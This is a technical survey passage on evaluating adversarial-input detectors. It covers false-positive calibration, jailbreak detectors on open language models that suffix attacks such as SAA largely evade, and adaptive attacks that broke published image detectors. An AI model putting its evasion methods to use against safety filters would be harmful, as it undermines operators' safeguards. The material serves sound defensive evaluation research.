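The AUC averages a detector's performance over all false positive rates, including ones that no operator would accept. Two hypothetical detectors show how much this can matter. Detector D scores 5 percent of clean inputs above every adversarial input and the other 95 percent below every adversarial input. Detector E scores 90 percent of adversarial inputs above every clean input and the other 10 percent in the same range as clean inputs.

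| | Detector D | Detector E |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Detection at a 1% false positive rate | 0% | 90% |
| Detection at a 5% false positive rate | 100% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy at the best threshold | 97.5% | 95% |

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, D detects no attacks, because its threshold has to be set among the highest-scoring clean inputs, which score above every attack. Yet D has higher accuracy than E when each uses its best threshold, measured here on equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs.

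Real detectors show milder versions of this. On CIFAR-10, Ben Hmida and colleagues report AUCs of 0.995 to 0.997 for NeuroTrace against three gradient-based attacks, but it caught only 89 to 91 percent of the adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The attack with the highest AUC had the lowest detection rate, though by only four images. *Dos and Don'ts* suggests computing the AUC only over false positive rates an operator could tolerate.

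### VoteAlign

Wan and Yang (2026) designed the VoteAlign detector for false positive rates well below 1 percent. It protects CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with class names. Three small networks score an image's features, and two of them are trained with extra weight on the clean images that are hardest to tell from attacks. VoteAlign rescales the three scores using clean data and averages them. It rejects an image only if the average exceeds a threshold and a separate linear classifier, using the same features, also labels it adversarial.

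VoteAlign's threshold was set on 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs using the Neyman-Pearson rule, with a target false positive rate of 0.1 percent and a 5 percent chance of exceeding it. The guarantee for the average score also covers the complete detector, because the linear classifier can only cancel alarms. VoteAlign and seven other detectors, all calibrated with the same images and rule, were then tested on another 100,000 clean photographs.

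VoteAlign raised 27 false alarms and caught 99.97 percent of successful PGD attacks, missing one of 3,066. The strongest competing detector, TTP, which measures how padding an image changes the model's response, raised 89 false alarms and caught 95.56 percent. The difference in detection was much larger for APGD-DLR, another gradient attack, where VoteAlign caught 99.48 percent and TTP caught 59.08 percent. Based on its 27 false alarms, VoteAlign's true false positive rate is below 0.037 percent with 95 percent confidence.

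The linear classifier accounts for much of the low false positive rate. Across ten retrained versions, adding it removed 62 percent of the false alarms that the average score produced on its own, while the mean number of missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8.

In the earlier example of a million inputs with 100 attacks, VoteAlign would raise about 270 false alarms and TTP about 890. Most alarms would still be false, but a person could plausibly review 270 images.

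These results are for an attacker who knows everything about CLIP, ignores the detector, and can change each pixel value by at most 3/255. Wan and Yang trained VoteAlign on 8,000 pairs of clean and PGD images with the same limit, so the main test closely resembled the training. The clean-data results are stronger evidence than the detection rates because the false positive rate doesn't depend on the attack.

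### Jailbreak detectors on real traffic

Wan and Yang's calibration and test photographs came from the same source. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim and colleagues examined what happens when calibration and test data come from different sources. They tested MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect, a linear probe and a perplexity filter on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using twelve families of published jailbreaks.

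Their clean prompts came from three collections. Dolly contains instructions that people wrote for training language models, while ToxicChat and WildChat contain prompts from real chatbot users. They set two thresholds for each detector, one on 200 Dolly prompts and one on about 1,000 harmless ToxicChat prompts, then measured false positives on 500 other prompts from each of ToxicChat and WildChat.

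MTK's thresholds, set on Dolly prompts for a target false positive rate of 5 percent, rejected 11.6 to 27.2 percent of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. The probe, GradSafe and the perplexity filter also exceeded the target on all four models. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded it. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the measured rate to about 9 percent, but most of the results were above that. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false positives, so the source of the calibration prompts mattered more than their number.

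Dolly prompts were also among the clean examples MTK and the probe had learned from, so those prompts got unusually low scores, which made the threshold for these two methods too low.

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought MTK's false positive rate back to 3.2–5.4 percent and showed how much of its apparent detection had come from rejecting too many prompts. The table gives the results for Llama-2, with detection averaged over the twelve families.

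| Detector | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold, 5% target | Detection, ToxicChat threshold, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

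At a target false positive rate of 1 percent, no detector based on model internals had an average detection rate above 41.6 percent on any of the four models, although average AUCs reached 0.962.

The averages hide attack families that a detector misses almost completely. For a suffix attack called SAA, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 on Llama-2 but caught only 11.4 percent of the prompts at a measured false positive rate of 5.4 percent. At a false positive rate of 7.6 percent, it would have caught all of them, the same pattern as detector D. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.2 percent of SAA prompts despite an AUC of 0.918. On Mistral, it caught every SAA prompt but only about a tenth of the prompts from another attack, AutoDAN.

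The SAA suffix caused much of the problem. Tehabsim and colleagues combined 850 different harmful requests with the attack's published template and suffixes, and MTK caught 11.2 percent of the resulting prompts on Llama-2 and 0.7 percent on Llama-3. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5 and 96.9 percent. The perplexity filter was the weakest detector overall, but it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, so it could supplement MTK if the allowed false positive rate were split between them.

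MTK's results also depend on which 1,600 reference prompts are drawn. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew them and changed nothing else, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The published version of MTK used favourable draws. Of the random seeds tested, its seed gave the highest average AUC on three models and the second highest on the fourth.

To see whether the choice of references caused such differences, they replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts in the style of SAA, and set the threshold again:

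| Model | SAA detected, before and after | Other eleven families detected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0%, 70.6% | 61.0%, 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2%, 100% | 78.5%, 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1%, 100% | 56.3%, 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8%, 32.4% | 47.2%, 9.5% |

Swapping in ordinary malicious prompts instead didn't improve detection of SAA on any model, so the improvement came from the style of the new references. On Mistral, the new references worsened every result, including detection of the attack they were meant to catch. An operator who adds examples of a newly discovered attack should therefore measure detection of all the older attacks again.

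At the 1 percent target, 500 test prompts should produce only five false positives, so the measured false positive rates are imprecise. GradSafe was adapted for three of the models and HiddenDetect for all four, and these adaptations may perform worse than the originals would. A missed prompt also doesn't necessarily lead to a harmful answer. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automatic judge had labeled harmful, only three gave help that someone could act on. None of the attackers was trying to evade the detectors, so the detection rates could be much lower against one who was.

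### When clean data drift

Even a threshold set on real traffic goes out of date as users, cameras or topics change. Small changes may not matter. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a feature-based detector with a 1 percent false positive target rejected 1.05 percent of clean images with added random noise of up to 8/255. With noise of up to 32/255, it rejected 12.38 percent, even though the test included only images whose predicted class the noise hadn't changed.

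Drift can also lower the scores of clean inputs, which is harder to notice because it doesn't lead to complaints about false positives. When Wan and Yang applied thresholds from ImageNet to photographs of food, Defend-CLIP, one of the rival detectors, rejected none of 2,000 clean images but caught only 35 percent of attacks. With a threshold set on food photographs, it caught 89 percent and rejected 0.1 percent of clean images.

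An operator can check for drift in either direction by regularly comparing recent scores with those used to set the threshold. The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test makes this comparison by measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) applied it to the scores of images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. At every severity level, the test distinguished the scores of images whose classification had suffered from those of unaffected images.

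Combining the conformal p-values of many inputs can push the false alarm rate above its intended level, because the p-values all depend on the same clean scores. Bates and colleagues show this for Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values. With three times as many new inputs as clean scores, a test meant to have a 5 percent false alarm rate has a rate of about 20 percent.

If the scores have drifted, the operator should reset the threshold using recent clean inputs. But live traffic may contain attacks, which push the threshold up. Suppose ten of 1,000 recent inputs are attacks and have the ten highest scores. If the threshold is the 991st smallest score, it is an attack's score, and the new detector will accept anything that scores no higher. An attacker could cause this deliberately by sending a burst of conspicuous inputs. Having a person review the highest-scoring inputs first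 is a sensible precaution. If the operator can estimate how many labels are wrong, *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) gives a version of the Neyman-Pearson rule that corrects for them by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold.

Some drift is predictable, so the operator can allow for it in advance. *USAD* (2026) describes a detector that tests batches of images rather than single ones. The paper also sets the threshold on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the same ten classes, so that the detector would flag only 1, 3 or 5 percent of those clean batches. An operator with several sources of clean data can compute a threshold for each and use the highest. This keeps the false positive rate near or below the target for every source, but the detector misses more attacks.

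Resetting the threshold restores the false positive rate but not the separation between attacks and clean inputs, as with curvature scores after robust training. When Wan and Yang moved GeoLID, a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), from ImageNet to satellite images, it rejected 57 percent of clean images against a target of 0.5 percent. A new threshold reduced this to 0.2 percent, but the share of attacks it detected fell from 84 to 29 percent. VoteAlign caught every attack on the same images with either threshold and flagged none of the 2,000 clean ones.

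Sometimes resetting the threshold is not enough, and the score itself needs rebuilding. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for models that write by gradually filling in a masked text. One of its signals compares the initial probability of words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", with that of words typical of compliance. The detector caught 78 percent of plainly harmful requests in English but 6 percent of those in Chinese, even with thresholds reset on harmless Chinese prompts. The model still refused 73 percent of the Chinese requests, but it refused in Chinese, and the detector's word list was in English. Deriving a new list from the model's own Chinese answers raised the AUC of the word-probability signal from 0.796 to 0.962.

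## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

Suppose a detector checks whether every pixel value is a multiple of 1/255. Ordinary image files pass because they store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Attack software works with decimals, so an image taken straight from its output fails. On ten thousand such images, the detector would catch every attack with no false positives, giving an AUC of 1. An attacker who knew about the check would round the pixels to multiples of 1/255 and, if rounding undid the attack, rerun the attack with a slightly larger margin.

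A detector may catch most oblivious attacks because it picks up a quirk of the attack software, like this one, that an adversarial input doesn't need to have. Testing against more attacks helps less than it seems to, since many of them share the same few stopping rules. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that, for any attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it and still isn't robust. They advise researchers to move results for oblivious attacks to an appendix.

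### The 2017 study of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested all ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They ran an oblivious attack on each detector first, then one designed with full knowledge of the detector. They tried an attacker with partial knowledge only where the oblivious attack had failed and the full-knowledge attack had worked. Their attack doesn't limit the size of the change to the input, so they measured how much each detector increased the mean $L_2$ change that the attack needed.

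Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even against the oblivious attack, and none withstood the informed attack. The table covers seven of the ten. Of the other three, one uses kernel density, one uses the principal components of hidden layers, and one tests whole sets of images.

| Detector | Oblivious Carlini-Wagner attack | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
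| Extra "adversarial" class in the network | Catches 98.5% on digits | Always succeeds, mean change rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | 98% accurate on digits | Always succeeds, mean change rises from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines inner layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Succeeds, mean change rises from 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Principal components of the pixels | Works on digits, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds |
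| Network limited to the leading principal components | Not reported | Succeeds with a smaller change than on an ordinary undefended network |
| Dropout uncertainty | Catches 75% on digits, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time, with much larger changes |
| Blurring the image | Undoes 80% of attacks on digits | Succeeds with no larger change |

Training a second network to recognise attacks worked very well on digits until the attacker knew about it. To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one network with an extra class. If $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's score, positive for a rejected input, the extra class gets the logit

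$$(Z_D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z(x)_j$$

Suppose the classifier's largest logit is 8. A detector score of 0.5 makes the extra logit 12, so the merged network labels the input adversarial. A score of −0.5 makes the extra logit 4, so the network keeps the classifier's original label. The standard attack on this merged network finds inputs that get past both the classifier and the detector. On digits, it needed changes only 10 to 13 percent larger than before. On CIFAR-10, these detectors were unusable even against oblivious attacks, because they rejected 40 percent of clean images when set to catch 70 percent of those attacks.

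*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) introduced the detector that examines inner layers. Carlini and Wagner found it hard to train, so the version they rebuilt may have been weaker than the original. But Metzen and colleagues had already found its main weakness, using an attack that combined the classifier's loss and the detector's in a weighted mix and changed each pixel value by at most 1/255. For some weightings, the detector's accuracy was close to chance while the classifier's fell below 30 percent.

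Retraining the detector on this attack raised its accuracy above 70 percent for every weight. The test used the same attack as the training, so it doesn't show how well the detector would catch a different attack by someone who knows about it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) develops the same idea, training a detector against attacks that try to fool both it and the classifier at once.

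Detecting attacks from the principal components of the pixels worked on digits only because the images have black borders. The last 74 of the 784 components lie mostly on the border and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images, so an attack that brightens a border pixel even slightly is easy to detect.

Limiting a network to the 25 leading components made it nearly three times as hard to mislead as the same network with all 784. But this was a simple fully connected network, and an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate and harder to attack. Blurring failed because averaging each 3 × 3 patch of pixels amounts to adding a convolutional layer, and the informed attacker included that layer in the network under attack.

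### Dropout uncertainty and a weak first attack

If $F_r(x)$ is the list of probabilities in run $r$ of $L$, each with random units switched off, the dropout score is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} \lVert F_r(x) \rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} F_r(x) \Big\rVert^2$$

$U(x)$ is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities, and it is zero if every run gives the same probabilities. The detector rejects an input $x$ if $U(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

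Carlini and Wagner first attacked the detector with the merged network, using $1 + U(x) - \tau$ in place of $Z_D(x) + 1$. The detector still caught 60 percent of the adversarial images, but they traced this to a badly scaled objective, so the figure was not evidence of robustness. $U$ is computed from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, while logits usually vary by only one. No single weight in the attack's loss could balance the two, so the optimisation rarely succeeded.

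Their next attack minimised the sum of the usual attack losses over several versions of the network, each with a fixed random set of units switched off. The loss didn't include $U$, but if every version predicts the target class, other random draws will probably do so too, and $U$ will be small. This attack succeeded 98 percent of the time.

The detector made the attack harder. On digits, the mean change to the image rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10, the mean change was 1.1, below the 1.74 that an attack with the usual $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 can reach. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten detectors that was "not completely broken". The attacker can't predict which units will be off, so the image has to mislead many networks at once. This is about as hard as making an attack transfer to an unknown network.

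### Principles for an adaptive test

Almost no defence came with an adaptive test in 2017. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen recent defences, most of which had such tests, and defeated or substantially weakened every one with techniques that were already well known. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without redesigning it. Their own attacks follow a few principles:

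1. Attack the whole system, including any blurring, added noise or other preprocessing, and keep the attack as simple as possible.
2. Find the part that matters. A complicated defence often depends on one or two components, and attacking those alone may be enough.
3. Choose an objective whose best possible value is a real failure, meaning an input that the network misclassifies and the detector accepts.
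4. Try several optimisers, including some that use only the system's outputs, and run them until the results stop improving.
5. Distrust the gradient if the loss surface is rugged or the gradient is close to zero.

The third principle is easy to violate. One of the thirteen defences has a separate, adversarially trained detector for each class, and accepts an image only if the detector for the predicted class gives it a high score. The developers tested it with an attack that first made the network misclassify the image, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. If the network labels a picture of a cat "dog", this attack may raise the truck detector's score instead of the dog detector's, so even a perfect optimiser could fail to get the image accepted.

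For each wrong class, Tramèr and colleagues altered the input to make the network predict that class and to raise the score of that class's detector. They then kept the best result over all classes. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the system's accuracy under attack fell from 30 to 11 percent. For a version that classifies images with the detectors alone, it fell from 55 to 37 percent. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, and the researchers doubt that another attack would do much better. The detectors were weaker than their developers thought but kept some robustness.

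### Misleading gradients

A gradient attack can also fail because the gradient points the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated and found them in seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference. Their workarounds defeated six of these defences completely and the seventh partly.

| Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong gradient | A step with no useful derivative, such as rounding | Run the step as it is, but use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
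| Random gradient | Random choices inside the defence | Average the gradient over many random choices |
| Vanishing or exploding gradient | A very long computation, such as an optimisation loop | Search over a different variable that avoids the loop |

Rugged loss surfaces can also make a defence look stronger than it is. K-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the loss jumps whenever the set of largest outputs changes. PGD found adversarial images against it almost by chance. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around the image, accuracy fell to 0.16 percent, compared with the 50.0 percent the developers had claimed.

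Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, turned this averaging into a general attack. At each step it follows

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(x + \eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

which estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss. They tested it on six defences that aim to classify adversarial images correctly rather than detect them. On CIFAR-10, smoothing a 100-step PGD attack lowered their accuracy by 1 to 21 percentage points. It left k-winners-take-all with 30.7 percent, far more than Tramèr and colleagues' attack did, so even a much improved attack can overstate robustness.

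Curvature detectors probably need the same care. In a ReLU network, the gradients of the logits are constant within each linear piece. The gradient of an exact curvature score therefore reflects only the changing probabilities, not how the curvature will jump when the input crosses into the next piece. A tester could substitute a smooth activation function when computing the gradient, or average over nearby points. A failed plain gradient attack on such a score is only weak evidence that the detector is robust.

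### Why two objectives mislead a test

An attack on a detector has to satisfy two conditions at once. The usual approach adds them together and minimises

$$L(x') + \lambda\, g(x')$$

where $L$ falls as the network moves towards the target class, $g$ is the detector's score, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Suppose that both terms must be negative for the attack to succeed, and that the search can reach three images:

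| Image | Classifier term | Detector term | Sum with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 3 | −7 |
| B | 3 | −10 | −7 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Only C succeeds, but the attack selects A or B instead at every weight $\lambda$, because C beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 2.25 and beats B only if $\lambda$ is below 0.44. A researcher who tried every weight would wrongly conclude that no adversarial image gets past the detector.

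Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this "perturbation waste", because the attack uses up its allowed change on a condition it has already met. Each step of their "selective" attack lowers the classifier's loss if the network doesn't yet give the target class, and lowers the detector's score if it does.

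Steps on one condition can undo progress on the other, so their "orthogonal" attack also removes the part of each step that affects the other condition. When the classifier's loss is the one to lower, the attack moves against

$$\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}\, \nabla g$$

(The paper's notation, read in the usual way, projects onto the wrong gradient.) If $\nabla L = (3, 4)$ and $\nabla g = (-1, 0)$, a small step against $\nabla L$ would raise the detector's score. The formula gives $(0, 4)$ instead, and a small step against that lowers the classifier's loss and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged.

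They tried both attacks on four published detectors that nobody had yet defeated. The first adds patterns to the network during training, chosen so that attacks tend to find them, and then checks for those patterns. The second trains another network on the activations of the classifier's dense layers. The third, the sensitivity detector, is based on the same observation about curved boundaries as the curvature detectors, and compares the network's predictions with those of a twin network that receives a transformed image. The fourth uses differences between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the success rate of the better attack at a false positive rate of 5 percent, for two limits on the $L_\infty$ change.

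| Detector | Success in the developers' tests | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted patterns | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense layers | Up to 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | Up to 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

With the larger limit, the attacks succeeded 62 to 98 percent of the time even when the detectors rejected half of all clean images. Every attack aimed for a random wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error. The result for neighbouring pixels is less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original classifier with a small neural network that has usable gradients. This result shows that an attacker can make the pixel statistics look ordinary, but the original classifier might respond differently.

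Neither attack was always better. On the dense-layer detector with the smaller limit, the selective attack succeeded 83 percent of the time and the orthogonal attack 37 percent. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against running their method on a new detector without adapting it.

### Warning signs and what a paper should report

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack got stuck:

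- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change doesn't always succeed.
- Random search finds adversarial inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit on the change doesn't raise the success rate.

One defence in their study had 80 percent accuracy under its developers' gradient attack but only 67 percent on images made for a different network. A better attack cut its accuracy to 30 percent. Another sign of a weak attack is a large gap between loss functions that usually perform alike. In the tests of the two-criteria detector, PGD succeeded 8.5 percent of the time with cross-entropy and over 32 percent with a loss based on logits. This gap led Tramèr and colleagues to the missing sign function. Claims that a stronger attack is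 infeasible also deserve suspicion. The developers of a defence that randomly resizes images called one such attack computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

At a minimum, a paper about a detector should give:

- what the attacker knows and how much the input may change;
- the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent or less, with a threshold set on clean data;
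- the share of attacks that the network misclassifies and the detector accepts, for a range of limits on the change;
- an attack designed for this detector, with its objective, number of steps, restarts and earlier failed attempts;
- results on something harder than handwritten digits;
- the code and trained models.

Many recent detectors meet only part of this standard. NeuroTrace, SAEgis and VoteAlign all report results at a low false positive rate or set their thresholds on clean data, but all three used oblivious attacks in their tests. Ben Hmida and Khan caution that testing a NeuroTrace detector only on attacks it was trained on can't establish that the method works regardless of the attack. *USAD* includes an attacker with full access to the classifier and the detector, but the attack maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic without a weight to balance the two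 terms, so it can have the problem that Bryniarski and colleagues describe.

Other papers report mostly measures that don't fix a false positive rate. *FeatureLens* (2025), which feeds 51 texture, edge and frequency measurements to a simple classifier, uses accuracy, AUC and F1 (which combines precision and detection rate). *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) compares feature-based detectors by F1, and *GradID* (2025), which scores the loss surface by the intrinsic dimensionality of its gradients, bases its claim of improvement on accuracy. Two papers from October 2026, *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), include attacks that target the detector. The value of such a test depends on how well the attack is suited to the detector.

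### When a breakable detector is still worth having

Defenders can reasonably object that real attackers seldom have full knowledge. Metzen and colleagues point out that a service must show users its classifications but can hide the detector's output. This works if the detector only alerts staff, but if it blocks inputs, the attacker learns something from each refusal. Athalye and colleagues think a credible test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and send queries, even if the weights stay secret.

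Keeping a detector secret helps less when attacks made on a copy also work on the original. In the 2017 study, attacks made on a copy of the extra-class detector, trained on the other half of the data, succeeded 98 percent of the time against the original. They needed a mean change of 5.3 on digits, well above the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner thought people might start to notice. Transferring attacks to an undefended network already took a change of 5.1, so the detector added little. For the dropout detector, 90 percent of attacks transferred, and a mean change of 4.23 raised this to 98 percent.

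Those copies closely resembled the originals. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, because networks trained from different starting points can differ greatly inside. *RAID* (2025) gives similar evidence from a different task, using seven detectors of AI-generated images. Attacks on one detector transferred mainly to others with the same kind of architecture, and each attack had a success rate of 7.5 percent or less against at least one detector. An unusual, private detector therefore gains more from secrecy than one built on the features of a popular public model.

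Evidence from commercial systems is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues optimised their images against several public models at once, which helps an attack transfer to models not used to create it. They misled the chatbots and also tested two commercial filters for explicit images. Both filters had flagged all ten original photographs with high confidence, but neither flagged the altered versions, so keeping the filters' weights private did not protect them. These filters look for nudity rather than adversarial changes, so a detector might have caught the images.

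Limiting queries helps against attackers who learn by trial and error. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that looks for suspicious series of queries. OARS, an attack designed to evade such detectors, still succeeded, but only by adding substantial noise to the image. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would need as much noise, but one attack is weak evidence for such a general claim. An attacker can also avoid sending a series of queries by preparing an image on public models and submitting it once.

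The remaining argument for a detector that can be evaded is that it makes attacks harder. Extra computing time adds little protection. Athalye and colleagues note that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one, and Bryniarski and colleagues' attacks took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet, using a single graphics processor. A detector helps more if it forces the attacker to make visible changes. It also helps if evading it takes the expertise to design a new attack by hand, at least until somebody publishes one. A detector that stops only people running standard attack software may still be worth its false positives, provided the operator doesn't rely on it to stop anyone else.

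## Checking a detection claim against what robust classifiers can do

A good adaptive attack takes skill to design, and a failed one is only weak evidence that a detector is robust. A quicker check uses the numbers reported in the paper. Tramèr proved in 2021 that a detector robust to changes of a given size can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of half that size, if computing time is ignored. A detection claim therefore implies that a classifier with a certain robustness exists, which can be compared with years of measurements of robust classifiers.

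### Building a classifier from a detector

Let $D$ be the network and its detector together. As before, $D$ is robust on a clean image $x$ up to size $\epsilon$ if it correctly labels $x$ and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$.

Now suppose an attacker changes $x$ into $\hat x$, at a distance of at most $\epsilon/2$. The new classifier sees only $\hat x$ and works as follows:

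1. Run $D$ on $\hat x$. If $D$ accepts it, output $D$'s label.
2. If $D$ rejects it, search all the points within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $D$ accepts, and output $D$'s label for that point.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

If $D$ is robust on $x$, the output is always correct. In step 1, $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so $D$ can't accept it with a wrong label. In step 2, call the accepted point $x'$. By the triangle inequality,

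$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so $D$'s label for $x'$ is also correct. Step 3 never happens, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $D$ accepts it.

For example, suppose an image has a single pixel of brightness 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, and a detector is robust to changes of up to 8. An attacker changes the brightness to 104, and the detector rejects the result. The classifier searches from 100 to 108 and finds that the detector accepts 107. That is only 7 away from the original, so the label for 107 must be right, even though the classifier has no access to the original.

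The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each group of three but can correct only one.

### How errors carry over

The new classifier is right on every image where $D$ is robust, so its error under attack at $\epsilon/2$ is no higher than $D$'s at $\epsilon$. Its error on clean images is also no higher than $D$'s, because it gives the same label as $D$ to every clean image that $D$ accepts, and step 2 may still correctly label a clean image that $D$ wrongly rejects.

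Few papers report the robust error of the whole system, but Tramèr gives an upper bound on it:

$$\text{robust error} \leq \text{false positive rate} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{error on clean images}$$

The sum counts some images twice, such as a clean image that the network mislabels and the detector also rejects, so the paper's real claim may be stronger. An AUC alone gives no useful bound, so HEAD's published results can't be checked this way.

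### The best robust classifiers in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy under the strongest known attack with changes of up to 8/255. In April 2026, the highest accuracy was 73.71 percent, for a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). That network, trained on 300 million synthetic images, labels 93.68 percent of clean images correctly.

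Some papers give a higher record, 75.28 percent. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported this figure for the same network with an added step that suppresses small variations in its features. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists the modified network as the most robust model. But RobustBench gives it 73.10 percent, measured with an attack that approximates the added step when computing gradients. That puts it slightly below the original network, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks first.

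Checking a detector at 8/255 requires a classifier's accuracy at 4/255, which the leaderboard doesn't list. For the top network in 2026, that accuracy must lie between 73.71 and 93.68 percent. In Tramèr's comparison, the best classifier of 2021 scored 85 percent at 2/255, 79 percent at 4/255 and 59 percent at 10/255, a loss of about 3 points for each extra 1/255. If the 2026 network's accuracy also falls at a steady rate, it is about 84 percent at 4/255.

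Suppose a paper reports that a detector for a CIFAR-10 network with 95 percent clean accuracy catches 98 percent of attacks at 8/255, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. The errors add up to at most 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 percent, so the result implies a classifier with at least 92 percent accuracy at 4/255. The best network of 2026 has an estimated accuracy about 8 points lower at 4/255, and even its accuracy on clean images is less than 2 points above 92 percent. Either the paper contains a breakthrough in robust classification or the attacks used to test the detector were too weak.

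A detection claim of 85 percent at 8/255 would have looked implausible in 2021, but it now implies a classifier about as good as the best one. The comparison should also account for training data, since a classifier trained on 300 million images is a lenient benchmark for a detector trained on the standard 50,000.

A detection claim can also be checked against clean accuracy, because the construction preserves it. Bunzel found that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.5 percent accurate on clean images, and that every robust network ranked at 8/255 was at least 4 percentage points less accurate. Adding a robust detector with few false positives to the ordinary network would imply that a robust classifier can exist without that drop in accuracy.

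### Published claims under the check

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Twelve implied a classifier more robust than the best one at the time, usually by a wide margin, and none of the papers mentioned this. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 claims that use an $L_\infty$ limit, which are for the Mahalanobis detector (Lee and colleagues), the noise test (Roth and colleagues), the generative classifier (Li and colleagues) and a detector that Ma and Liu published in 2019.

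| Detector | Claimed robust accuracy | Size for the classifier | Best classifier, 2021 | Best classifier, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | At least 96% at 4/255 | 2/255 | 85% | At most 95.23% |
| Noise test | At least 66% at 8/255 | 4/255 | 79% | At least 73.71% |
| Mahalanobis | At least 81% at 20/255 | 10/255 | 59% | At most 73.71% |
| Generative classifier | At least 80% at 26/255 | 13/255 | 44% | At most 73.71% |

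The last column follows from the leaderboard. A network's accuracy can't be higher at 10/255 than at 8/255, or higher under attack than on clean images, where the highest accuracy listed is 95.23 percent. Three of the four claims therefore still imply a classifier better than any on the leaderboard.

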